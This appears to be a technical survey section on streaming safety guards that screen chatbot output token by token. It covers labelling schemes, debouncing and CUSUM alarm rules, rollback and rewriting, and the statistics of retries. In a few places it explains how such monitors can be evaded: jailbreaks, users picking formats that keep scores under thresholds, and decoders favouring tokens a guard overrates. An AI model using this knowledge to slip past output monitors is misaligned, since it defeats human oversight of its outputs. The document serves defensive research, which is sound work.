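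In this design, the second copy runs only after the first guard raises an alarm, so its prediction can only cancel an alarm. If the first guard passes "for those who are determined", the second copy never runs. The second copy may also write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning while the chatbot continues generating, so a short buffer could run out before the verdict arrives.

FreoStream built its adapter's training data from responses that Qwen3Guard-Stream had flagged, including harmless ones. GPT-4o used each prefix to summarize how the response would likely continue, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the summary with the real continuation so that poor predictions could be discarded. GPT-4o then wrote reasoning that led to the known correct verdict. The final set has 6,240 examples.

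The team also retrained the first guard, using a method that it calls safety-aligned optimisation. The method computes two gradients, which are the directions in which training would change the guard's weights. One, g_s, comes from token-level safety labels, and the other, g_r, comes from the reasoning examples. The method keeps only the part of g_r that lies along g_s, which is c × g_s for some number c. The update is then

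g_s + λ × c × g_s = (1 + λc) × g_s

The reasoning examples therefore change the size of each step (and could reverse it if c were negative enough) but add no new direction. Any improvement in the first guard must come from this reweighting or from the token labels. Those labels came from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, while the guard in the main experiments has 0.6 billion parameters, so the improvement may just come from learning from a larger model.

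### Labels for sentences and words

Yu and colleagues label sentences so that they don't have to find the exact token where a response turns unsafe. For SentGuard, released in June 2026, they found the first sentence with unsafe evidence in each harmful response and cut the response at several points around it. Each harmful response supplies up to two prefixes labelled safe, which end before this sentence, and up to three labelled unsafe, which end shortly after the response turns unsafe. The complete response is also labelled unsafe. Safe responses supply one early prefix and the full text.

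Training has two stages. SentGuard first learns to judge complete responses, then trains on a mixture of complete responses and prefixes, with four times the weight on the prefixes:

L = L_full + 4 × L_sent

SentGuard is a language model that writes its verdict as text instead of using a classification head. After the verdict, it writes a risk level and a description of what the response is doing, such as refusing or giving a warning. Its middle label, "uncertain", is for text that shows signs of risk but not enough evidence to decide. Qwen's "controversial" label is for text that people disagree about whether to call harmful, and more text would not necessarily resolve that disagreement. "Uncertain" suits a response that has reached "for those who are determined", because the next sentence will probably settle the question. However, the sampling rules that Yu and colleagues describe assign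 only "safe" and "unsafe", so it is unclear how prefixes get the "uncertain" label.

The "sentences" are often shorter than real sentences, because the software ends one at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, including those in abbreviations, decimal numbers and web addresses. They average about 10 tokens, so the guard may still have to judge an incomplete thought.

The Streaming Content Monitor uses labels for individual words. Li and colleagues first tried asking a strong language model to find the harmful words, and also tried comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one. Neither method gave sensible labels. They settled on a simpler rule. A language model labels each sentence, and software then marks the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful, while words such as "the" and "of" stay benign.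 A person can see why each word has its label, even though people did not write the labels.

These labels don't reflect the whole prefix, so a benign sentence after a harmful one gets only benign labels, while Qwen would label that whole sentence unsafe. In "Set the trap near the river", the rule would mark "river" as harmful along with "set" and "trap". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss some nuances of harmful text.

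To give the monitor a sense of the whole response, they train it with two kinds of supervision. A token scorer learns the word labels. A second scorer learns the label of the complete response from its last token, and the developers remove it after training. A third part of the loss connects the two:

L = α × L_tok + (1 − α) × L_hol + β × L_logic

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok)

Here c_hol is the score for the whole response, c_tok is the highest score of any token, and α and β set the balance between the parts. If the whole-response score is 0.95, the logic loss is 1.43 when the highest token score is 0.2 and 0.10 when it is 0.9. The formula therefore trains the monitor to find at least one harmful token in every harmful response. When c_hol is close to 0, the loss is also close to 0 even if some token has a high score, so only the word labels train the monitor not to flag safe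 responses.

### Learning without token labels

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that token labels not only cost money but also do harm, because they teach a guard to react to isolated keywords. The researchers also expect a guard for complete text to contain the necessary signals already, since it has to gather evidence as it reads to judge the full text well.

To extract those signals, they use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at any time. Many such features correspond to recognisable concepts. The team runs safe and unsafe samples through an existing guard and records the highest activation of each feature in each sample. Feature j then gets the score

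s_j = (mean in unsafe samples − mean in safe samples) / (standard deviation in unsafe samples + standard deviation in safe samples)

A feature with means of 4 and 1, and standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, scores (4 − 1) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's current activation by its score, adds up the results, and stops the response if the total passes a threshold.

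This takes only one label per sample, so an operator with a new policy could select new features without labelling tokens or retraining the guard. The method is described as "training-free", but Fang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen for their main experiments, though they say published ones could be used instead. The selection may also favour features that track the subject of a text instead of the harm in it. If most samples about poaching are unsafe, a feature for illegal hunting will score well and could fire on a harmless sentence such as "Poaching is illegal".

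Kelp, from Alibaba's AAIG group, also learns from whole-response labels, but it assumes that a harmful response starts out benign, then turns harmful and stays that way. Training pushes the predictions for the first 10 tokens of every response towards "benign" and those for the last 10 towards the response's own label. For the tokens in between, one penalty discourages frequent changes in the score, and another discourages drops in the estimated harm.

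These rules don't determine where the score should rise. If the score never falls, its total change is the same whether it jumps at token 50 or climbs slowly until the end. Kelp has to learn the location from patterns that recur across many responses. Training also labels a response's first words benign, which is wrong when the answer is harmful from the start.

### Reading text or reading activations

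NExT-Guard reads the hidden states of a guard, which processes the chatbot's text like any other external guard. Kelp reads the hidden states of the chatbot itself. It compresses the state at each new token into a smaller list of numbers and uses it to update a running memory s:

s_t = (1 − z) ⊙ s_(t−1) + z ⊙ ŝ_t

Here ŝ_t is a proposed new memory, z contains values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. When an entry of z is 0.1, Kelp keeps 90% of the old value. It learns to make z larger when the evidence of harm is strong. A summary of the prompt provides the starting memory, and a final layer turns each s_t into a risk score.

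Li, Wu and colleagues add a step to Kelp that is meant to anticipate rising risk. It pushes the memory a little further in the direction of its latest change. In use, the extra push is only 1/2048 of that change (less than 0.05%), so it can have hardly any effect. Kelp is therefore better described as accumulating evidence than as forecasting.

Because Kelp reuses the chatbot's calculations, it adds only 20 million parameters, compared with 600 million in the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. Kelp also uses the chatbot's tokens, so there is no need to match two tokenizers. After a rollback, the software only has to restore one short list of numbers.

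However, the chatbot's hidden states exist to help it predict the next token, and Li, Wu and colleagues warn that the latest one may reflect superficial wording more than risk. They built Kelp's memory partly to compensate for this. Kavumba and colleagues add that a native guard is tied to a particular version of its model. Retraining Kelp takes only about an hour for 9,000 examples on an 8-billion-parameter model. But developers may also need new labelled responses from each new version, since Li, Wu and colleagues argue that a guard should be tested on text from the model it protects.

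A text-only guard such as StreamGuard avoids this retraining. It is also the only option for a company that uses someone else's model through an online service, because the provider usually returns the text but not the activations.

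## When unsafe scores become a decision: debouncing in theory

A streaming guard produces a label or a score for every token, and the software needs a rule for when to act on them. The simplest rule is to intervene at the first unsafe label. But a 500-token answer gives the guard 500 chances to make a mistake, so even an accurate guard would interrupt many harmless answers. With debouncing, the software waits until the unsafe signal repeats. The word comes from electronics, where a switch's contacts bounce for a few milliseconds when someone presses it, so the circuit ignores the signal until it settles.

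### Two flagged tokens in a row

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* counts a response as flagged from token i only if the guard labels both token i and token i − 1 "unsafe" or "controversial". The response then takes the harm category of token i. Kavumba and colleagues adopted the same rule for their streaming tests.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | controversial | unsafe | unsafe |
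| Response flagged? | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The rule ignores token 2 because the tokens on either side are safe. Tokens 5 and 6 have different labels, but both count toward a flag, so the rule raises one at token 6. In loose mode, it would raise the flag at token 7.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the second token can help. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of safe tokens, its errors are independent, and a safe answer has 500 tokens. The chance of at least one false alarm is

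- one flag: 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%
- two flags in a row: 499 × 0.001² ≈ 0.05%

The second line multiplies the 499 neighbouring pairs by the chance that both tokens in a pair are wrong. On these assumptions, waiting for one more token makes false alarms almost 800 times rarer.

However, real errors cluster. The guard reads nearly the same text at token 201 as at token 200, so whatever misled it once will probably mislead it again. Suppose the guard still flags 0.1% of safe tokens, but half of its wrong flags are followed by another. The errors then come in runs that average two tokens, and a safe 500-token answer contains 0.25 runs on average. The one-flag rule therefore raises a false alarm in about 22% of safe answers (1 − e^(−0.25)). Half of the runs reach a second token, so the two-token rule only cuts this to about 12%, and requiring a third token would still leave about 6%.

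In the worst case, the guard makes the same mistake on every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard that had learned to judge the prompt instead of the answer. It flagged safe answers to harmful-sounding questions, and in an intermediate version, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens. Debouncing does little to prevent these errors, because the guard still sees the same prompt when it reads the next token. The team had to retrain the guard on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt.

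A second model's verdict may be more independent evidence than the same guard's score on another token. *PGuard* describes an optional setup in which its small attached guard scores all text and passes only flagged content to a separate reasoning guard. FreoStream's second verdict serves the same purpose, but it comes from a copy of the same model, so it may repeat some of the first guard's mistakes.

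### What the extra token costs

Debouncing also delays correct alarms. Suppose the guard catches each unsafe token with probability d, independently of the others, and let E be the expected number of unsafe tokens before the two-token rule fires. If the guard misses the first token, the count starts again after one token. If it catches the first and misses the next, the count starts again after two. Therefore

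E = (1 − d)(1 + E) + d(1 − d)(2 + E) + 2d²

which gives E = (1 + d) / d². A one-flag rule takes 1/d tokens on average.

| Chance of catching each unsafe token | One flag | Two flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 tokens | 2.3 tokens |
| 0.5 | 2 tokens | 6 tokens |

Six tokens fit easily into CARE's 40-token buffer. The two-token rule reduces detection more when the harmful answer is very short. If an answer has three tokens, all unsafe, and d is 0.5, the one-flag rule catches it 87.5% of the time and the two-token rule 37.5%.

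Clustering makes the actual delay shorter than the calculated one. Because of how the Qwen team labelled the training data, Qwen3Guard-Stream should usually keep flagging once it detects the harm. The second flag then comes right after the first, so the rule adds a delay of about one token. If the guard never detects the harm, neither rule will trigger.

These comparisons favour debouncing because they keep the guard's threshold fixed. An operator could also reduce false alarms by keeping the one-flag rule and raising the threshold. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) makes the fairer comparison for a different failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. It tests rules that require 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row, each with the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy validation responses raise an alarm.

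Requiring a longer run of flags before an alarm allowed lower thresholds, but the alarms came no earlier. For the simplest detector on a Mistral model, the median first alarm came 108 tokens after the repetition loop began when one flag was required, 110 when 16 were required and 114 when 64 were required. For another detector on the same model, the delays were 44, 48 and 80 tokens. A two-token rule requires a much shorter run than 16 or 64, and repetition loops differ from harmful text. Still, the result suggests that a stricter threshold would also provide some of debouncing's apparent benefit.

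### Using the size of the score

A label hides how confident the guard is. HaloGuard 2.0, which the company Astroware AI released in November 2026, gives each token an unsafe probability p and applies a rule with two arms. It flags the answer at token t if

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70

Scores of 0.72 and 0.71 on neighbouring tokens trigger the rule, and so does a single 0.98. The sequence 0.80, 0.40, 0.80 does not.

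Lenin and colleagues added the high threshold for answers such as "Sure. Step 1: …", where the harm may be only a few tokens long. They required any rule for their English guard to be able to flag a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Rules that need long runs of high scores can't do this, but they can still score well in tests because most test sets contain few such answers. The multilingual version of HaloGuard doesn't meet this requirement. It needs three tokens in a row with scores of at least 0.675, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

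The high threshold weakens the protection against false alarms, since one confident mistake is again enough to trigger one. In the earlier illustration with independent errors, suppose 5% of the wrong flags score 0.975 or more. The high threshold alone would then raise a false alarm in about 2.5% of safe 500-token answers, compared with 0.05% for the two-token rule.

The two numbers also depend on the data. The team found them by trying many combinations on the same benchmarks it used to test the guard. When it chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other, the score hardly changed, so the thresholds were not badly overfitted to individual examples. An operator with different traffic would still need to check them.

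**Averaging over a window** also smooths out isolated errors, and some production classifiers smooth their scores in a similar way. Suppose the software averages the last ten scores and acts when the average reaches 0.5. If the scores jump from 0.05 to 0.95 at the onset, the average reaches 0.5 on the fifth unsafe token. A single wrong score of 0.95 raises the average only to 0.14. But averaging also hides short harmful passages, since three unsafe tokens raise the average only to 0.32. Lenin and colleagues rejected window averages for this reason.

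A third approach adds up evidence over the whole answer. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a small network to produce a number q between 0 and 1 for each token. They call it a hazard, which roughly means the chance that the answer becomes harmful at this token if it hasn't already. The accumulated risk is

R_t = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_t)

and the detector fires when R reaches 0.5. Hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give R = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the detector fires although no single token would have justified it.

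R can never fall, so small hazards accumulate over a long answer. If every token has a hazard of only 0.1%, R passes 0.5 at token 693, even though nothing in the answer stands out. To counter this, training penalises a high final R on safe answers, so the network learns to give ordinary text hazards very close to zero. On one of the two data sets that Garg and colleagues used, most false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe answers. But that was also true of Kelp, whose score can fall again. Part of the problem is that a long answer gives any detector more chances to make a mistake.

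### Undoing the evidence after a rollback

HaloGuard latches its verdict, so once the rule fires, the answer stays marked unsafe whatever the later scores are. This works if the software then ends the answer. In a rollback loop, the latch would make the guard reject every rewrite, so the software must clear it when deleting the tokens that triggered it.

When the software deletes tokens, it has to return the accumulated risk R to its value just before the cut. Suppose R was 0.30 at token 80 and 0.62 at token 120, and the software deletes tokens 81 to 120. It should set R back to 0.30. If R stays at 0.62, it can't fall below the threshold, so every rewrite fails. If the software sets R to zero, the detector loses the evidence from the 80 tokens that remain. The software therefore has to save R as the answer grows, along with the internal memory of the network that calculates the hazards. With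 a window average, it has to restore the scores of the last tokens before the cut.

Even when R is restored correctly, the rewrite can have little room before it reaches the threshold. If R was already 0.48 at token 80, the product of the (1 − q) terms in the new text must stay above 0.5 / 0.52, or about 0.96. A 40-token rewrite would reach the threshold with an average hazard of only 0.1% per token. This problem doesn't arise in TRACE's own design, because TRACE steers the model by editing its activations and does not delete text.

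### Quickest change detection

Statisticians studied this kind of decision long before language models existed. In the set-up that *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) describes, data follow one distribution up to an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. An observer sees the data one item at a time and has to notice the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. E. S. Page proposed a method for industrial inspection in 1954, known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running total S:

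S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(p_1(x_t) / p_0(x_t)))

Here x_t is the newest observation, and p_0 and p_1 are its probabilities before and after the change. S rises when an observation is more probable after the change than before it, and falls when it is less probable. The method raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Because S cannot go below zero, a long safe opening does not delay a later alarm.

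For a guard that flags 0.1% of safe tokens and 50% of unsafe ones, each flag adds ln(0.5 / 0.001), or about 6.2, and each unflagged token subtracts about 0.7. With h = 10, two flags cause an alarm if no more than three unflagged tokens separate them. A single flag's contribution falls to zero after nine unflagged tokens. If errors are independent, this version catches unsafe text after about four tokens on average, while the two-token rule needs six. But it raises a false alarm in about 0.2% of safe 500-token answers, compared with 0.05% for the two-token rule. Raising h to 12 removes most of the tolerance for gaps, which lowers the false-alarm rate and lengthens the delay.

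In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on how good this trade-off can be. If a detector raises a false alarm no more than once every γ safe observations on average, then for large γ its worst-case average delay is at least about

ln(γ) / D

where D is the average evidence that each observation provides after the change. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's measure of delay. The logarithm is good news for an operator. For the guard in the example, D is about 2.8, so making false alarms ten times rarer should add only about ln(10) / 2.8, or 0.8 tokens, to the delay.

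CUSUM can also estimate where the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs it over a user's prompt to find text an attacker added to the end, and takes the last point where the total was zero as the start of the addition. A rollback loop could use the same estimate to decide how far back to cut, although a guard that reacts late would still leave some unsafe tokens in place.

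### How well the theory fits text

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested the theory on language models, using false statements instead of harmful ones. Itkin allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens and estimated that the best possible detector would need about 1.3 tokens to detect a hallucination. His CUSUM detector, which used scores from a trained network, took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the hallucinated responses.

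The false-alarm budget was generous. At about one per 100 tokens, a safe 500-token answer would produce about five false alarms if the monitor kept running. Itkin notes that, for his 120-token responses, limiting false alarms to 1% of clean responses would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. An operator who reads a "1% false-alarm rate" needs to know whether it applies to tokens or to answers.

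Most of the improvement in Itkin's experiment came from better scores. With a one-token rule, the delay was 30.8 tokens for a simple linear classifier and 17.9 for a more flexible one. Adding CUSUM to the flexible classifier reduced the delay to 13.4. These results come from one data set, but they suggest that a developer with limited time should improve the guard before refining the rule.

Several assumptions behind the classical results fail for text:

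- **Independent observations.** The correlation between neighbouring scores in Itkin's data was 0.94. The formula for independent scores predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens, and the standard correction for correlation predicted about 126. The actual delay was 11.5, so neither formula would have helped an operator choose a buffer length.
- **Known distributions.** Nobody knows the true p_0 and p_1 for a guard's scores. When Itkin modelled his data with simple bell curves, CUSUM took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier.
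- **One kind of safe text.** An answer about drug doses will usually have higher risk scores than a cake recipe, even if both are safe. A threshold with a low average false-alarm rate may still interrupt nurses constantly.
- **A permanent change.** Harmful text can stop. In Itkin's data, a false passage lasted about 11 tokens on average, which leaves little time to accumulate evidence.
- **Text that ignores the detector.** The classical set-up treats the data after the change as given. A user who knows the rule can ask for a format that keeps the scores below the threshold.

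A newer branch of statistics, sequential testing with "e-processes", avoids some of these assumptions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one such method, E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025. After each step, a separate model scores the text so far, and the method calculates

M_t = p(s_1, …, s_t | bad output) / p(s_1, …, s_t | good output)

where s_1 to s_t are the scores so far. It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that, for good outputs, the chance of ever reaching this level is at most α. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. The guarantee applies to whole responses of any length, which is the unit an operator cares about, and the scores don't need to be independent, because the formula uses the probability of the entire sequence.

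In practice, developers have to estimate these probabilities from examples, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. A second version of E-valuator sets the threshold from a calibration sample instead. It can detect more failures, but its limit on false alarms holds only with high probability, since an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. Neither version guarantees a short delay. If M falls during a long safe opening, later unsafe text has to raise it back up before an alarm is possible, whereas CUSUM's total never drops below zero.

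A rollback loop also continues generating text after an alarm. Itkin analyzes detection only up to the first alarm and leaves open how to restart the detector, and E-valuator's guarantee covers a single sequence of scores. After a rollback, the model generates a new continuation because the detector fired, so the new text depends on the detector's earlier decisions.

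## Rewriting after a rollback: methods and the theory of retries

After a rollback, the model resumes from the last visible token with an empty buffer and the same question that led to the flagged text. Some rewriting methods refill the buffer by changing next-token probabilities, and others by changing the text that the model continues.

### Ways to refill the buffer

The simplest method is resampling, in which the model continues from the same text with the same settings and may produce something different by chance. This can work if the flagged passage was unlikely, but it works badly after a successful jailbreak, which makes a harmful continuation likely.

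Contrastive decoding lowers the probability of tokens that an unsafe model would choose. A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Contrastive decoding runs a second model on the same text and subtracts its logits:

l'(v) = l_expert(v) − α × l_amateur(v)

Here v is a candidate token, the "expert" is the chatbot, the "amateur" is a model that readily complies with harmful requests, and α sets the strength. Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the expert. Their amateur was an uncensored version of the same model, with a system prompt that told it to obey every command. The amateur supplies only logits, not any of the answer's text.

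Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities, so a token's new probability is proportional to p_expert / p_amateur^α. Suppose the expert gives "First" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 30%, while the amateur gives them 90% and 1%. "First" is twice as likely as "Sorry" under the expert alone, but with α = 0.5 "Sorry" becomes almost five times as likely as "First".

The division can also favor nonsense. At α = 1, a token with a probability of 0.01% from the expert and 0.0001% from the amateur has a ratio of 100, while "Sorry" has a ratio of 30. This may be why strong settings ruined the answers when Hu and colleagues applied the method to every token. In the rollback loop, the method affects only the replacement text.

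Reward-guided decoding adds a score instead of subtracting one. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Each candidate token v gets the score

s(v) = LM(v | x) + w × r(x, v)

where x is the text so far, LM is the language model's own score, r is the reward for the text with v added, and w is a weight. Scoring the whole vocabulary would take too long, so ARGS considers only the k most likely tokens. It then picks the best one or samples among them. Khanov and colleagues found that a large w made the text less coherent, possibly because it favours short-term rewards.

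In CARE's version, the reward is the guard's logit for "safe", and k is 10. Rewriting a 40-token buffer takes 400 guard evaluations, compared with one to check the finished buffer. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS as a baseline with k set to 25, which would bring the same rewrite to 1,000 evaluations. The method also can't steer towards a refusal if none of the k candidates could begin one.

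CARE's own method, introspection, changes the context. The software shows the model the user's question and the model's answer, including the hidden draft, with a warning that the model may have responded inappropriately to a harmful request. It also asks the model for a brief self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", which becomes the new text. If the criticism is shorter than the buffer, the model continues the answer until the buffer is full. If it is longer, the software keeps only the first b tokens.

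In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery. The draft warns against it, then begins a list of methods for performances and events. The guard flags it just after it suggests sprinkling water. Deleting 40 tokens removes the list and most of the sentence that introduces it, so the user would read something like this (paraphrased):

> Slippery walkways are dangerous, so this isn't a good idea. However, if you need to... Oh I'm sorry, I just realized that someone could misuse my previous answer. Here is how to make a walkway less slippery.

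The real answer goes on to recommend anti-slip mats and warning signs. An apology would be especially strange after a false alarm, because the prompt labels the request as harmful. An apology in the middle of a program could also stop the program from running.

Shallow introspection is a variant that uses less compute because it skips the separate criticism. The software inserts the opening words of the apology, and the model continues from there. After those words, a change of direction is the natural continuation.

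*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) divides the answer into "claims", which end where the model gives a high enough probability to a full stop, a line break or a similar token. When the guard rejects a claim, the system deletes and resamples it, which avoids most of the broken sentences that a fixed 40-token cut produces. If the answer stops making progress, the system masks, shuffles or adds noise to stored values in the KV cache. These changes make the next attempt more varied but do not steer it specifically towards safe text.

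### Refusing or handing over

An operator can also skip the rewrite and end the answer with a fixed refusal. This takes no further generation and keeps the model from returning to the harmful subject. But the user then loses the rest of the answer with every false alarm, so a fixed refusal makes most sense for the most dangerous subjects or for a guard with very few false alarms.

A handover sends the conversation to another model, perhaps a larger or more cautious one. The new model can't use the first model's KV cache, so it has to process the question and the visible text from the start. It also has to continue an opening it didn't write, and the user may notice a change in style. A handover is most useful when further attempts by the first model would mostly fail to produce a safe rewrite.

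### How much retries help

If each attempt passes the guard independently with probability a, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − a)^N. With a = 0.3 and N = 5, this is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The loop makes 2.8 attempts on average, so with a 40-token buffer, the user waits for about 151 tokens when an answer is flagged.

The formula is too optimistic if *a* varies between answers. Suppose *a* still averages 0.3, but is 0.59 for half of the flagged answers and 0.01 for the other half, perhaps because a jailbreak has worked on those.

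| Chance that every attempt fails | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a = 0.3 | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| Half have 0.59, half have 0.01 | 70% | 48% | 45% |

In the mixed case, doubling the number of attempts from five to ten barely helps, because after five failures the answer almost certainly belongs to the difficult half and the next attempt has less than a 2% chance of passing. An operator who measures only the average pass rate would not see this.

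### Going further back

Sometimes the visible text makes a safe continuation unlikely. If an answer has reached "You will need the following chemicals:", most natural continuations are lists of chemicals. The model can still refuse, but only by breaking off abruptly. If the software also deletes that sentence, a refusal becomes a much more natural continuation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the same problem in systems that block forbidden tokens one at a time, because they commit to a prefix even when its most probable continuations are errors.

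Suppose that 5% of rewrites pass after a 40-token rollback and 40% pass after a 120-token rollback. Five attempts after the shorter rollback generate 200 tokens, and all five fail 77% of the time. One attempt after the longer rollback fails only 60% of the time, so it is more likely to succeed with 80 fewer tokens.

The software can roll back only the text still in the buffer, unless it erases words from the user's screen. This is a reason to prefer a longer buffer to more retries, and Hu and colleagues' experiments also suggest this choice. An operator with a 120-token buffer could delete 40 tokens at first, then 80, then all 120 if the earlier rewrites fail. However, a longer buffer makes the user wait longer at the start of every answer.

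### Safe blocks and safe responses

Even with a perfect guard and unlimited retries, checking an answer block by block gives different results from choosing among complete safe answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to start its answer with opening A or opening B, and both pass the guard. Of the possible endings, 90% are safe after A but only 10% are safe after B.

Suppose a model is equally likely to start with opening A or opening B, and the ending is safe 90% of the time after A but 10% of the time after B. A system that samples complete answers and keeps the first safe one ends up with opening A 90% of the time, because safe answers with opening A have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and those with opening B have 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A block-by-block system accepts either opening as soon as it appears, then resamples only the ending until it passes, so it ends up with each opening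 half the time.

Both systems always produce a safe final answer if attempts are unlimited. With a limit of five, the complete-answer system fails every attempt only 3% of the time, while the block-by-block system does so about 30% of the time, almost always after opening B. However, the complete-answer system can't stream, because it has to finish an answer before it can accept it.

Kang and colleagues claim to prove that the two procedures give the same distribution. They assume that any answer with an unsafe prefix is itself unsafe, and that at least one safe answer exists. The example meets both conditions, so the theorem is false. The proof rescales probabilities incorrectly after rejections. In the example, their algorithm accepts 90% of endings after opening A and 10% after opening B, so the rescaling has to use a different number for each opening. The proof uses 50%, the overall share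 of safe answers, for both. Their statistical bound on the risk of the finished system doesn't rely on this theorem.

*AdapTrack* (2025) derives the general formula for systems that remove invalid tokens at each step, and the formula contains the same path-dependent rescaling. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model generates three random binary digits and exactly one must be 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3. Step-by-step filtering gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though two valid strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1.

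A forecasting guard could supply the missing information. If Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard correctly gave opening A a harm score of 0.1 and opening B a score of 0.9, the software could restore the 90:10 ratio by accepting A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The usual rule of blocking anything above a fixed score would not restore that ratio.

### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

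Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study what happens when such forecasts contain errors. A process verifier is a model that scores unfinished text. For a yes-or-no rule, the ideal score V is the probability that the language model's own continuation will satisfy the rule. With exact scores, a system can choose one token or block at a time and still get the same distribution of answers as selecting among complete ones.

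However, small errors accumulate. In one of their examples, a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the rule forbids c. The verifier slightly overrates any text that ends in a. With an error of 10%, the system picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The bias is hard to detect in one letter, but a string of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 a's, well outside the usual range of roughly 4,900 to 5,100. Every string still obeys the rule, but the error changes how often each valid string appears.

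In another example, which is closer to a guard with a detection lag, the verifier's score always comes one step late, so it can't help choose the next token. It can still show that the previous choice was bad, but a system that can't roll back can't use this information.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB, which generates text as a random walk that sometimes goes backwards. At each step, the software has two kinds of move available:

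- It can add a possible next token or block, with a weight equal to the model's probability for it times the verifier's score for the extended text.
- It can delete the last token or block, with a weight equal to the score of the current text.

Half the time, VGB makes no move. Otherwise, it picks a move in proportion to these weights. If the current text scores 0.8 but its continuations average 0.2, the chance that a move goes backwards is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the two scores are equal, a move is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. So unlike CARE, VGB often deletes text that nothing has flagged.

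The main theorem assumes that the verifier's score is always within a fixed factor of the ideal one, and that an exact check is available for complete answers. Then the distribution of completed answers can be made as close as desired to the correct one, however long the answers are. A weaker result requires the verifier to be accurate only on average and doesn't require the exact final check. It guarantees only that typical good answers don't become much rarer than they should be.

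The method takes a lot of computation. The number of steps in a walk grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, so 500 tokens would take about 250,000 steps before other factors, or a few hundred if the walk used 40-token blocks. The bound on steps also grows with the fourth power of the verifier's error. In the earlier example, a guard that gives both openings a perfect score overrates B tenfold, which multiplies the bound by 10,000. Most walks also end on an unfinished answer, so the software has to repeat them or use a modified version.

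These guarantees do not apply to CARE, which goes back a fixed distance and stops after a fixed number of attempts. VGB may have to return to the first token, which a service can't do once the user has read it. Late information about a bad choice therefore helps a chat service only if it can still undo that choice. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks such as balancing brackets and writing Python test cases, not on harmful requests.

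### Retries and the guard's mistakes

A rewrite can pass the guard because it is safe or because the guard missed the harm. Each retry adds another chance of either outcome. Suppose 5% of a model's rewrites are safe after a difficult jailbreak, and the guard passes all safe rewrites and 10% of unsafe ones. A single attempt produces an unsafe rewrite that passes 9.5% of the time. With up to five attempts, an unsafe rewrite gets through 36% of the time, and about two-thirds of the rewrites that pass are unsafe. If 90% of rewrites are safe instead, about 1% of those that pass are unsafe.

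Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write code repeatedly until it passed a short set of tests, then ran a much longer set to find errors the first had missed. Passing solutions from weaker models were more often wrong, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) later replicated this result. The error rate also rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks early and only the hard ones remained. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that analysis.

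A safe response can be easier to find than a correct program, because almost any model can write a refusal. The problem should therefore be smaller for methods that steer strongly towards refusal, and larger for plain resampling. Reward-guided decoding carries an extra risk when the same guard provides the reward and checks the result, because the decoder searches for tokens with high safety scores, including tokens that the guard overrates. Using a separate guard for the final check would reduce this risk if the two guards make different mistakes.

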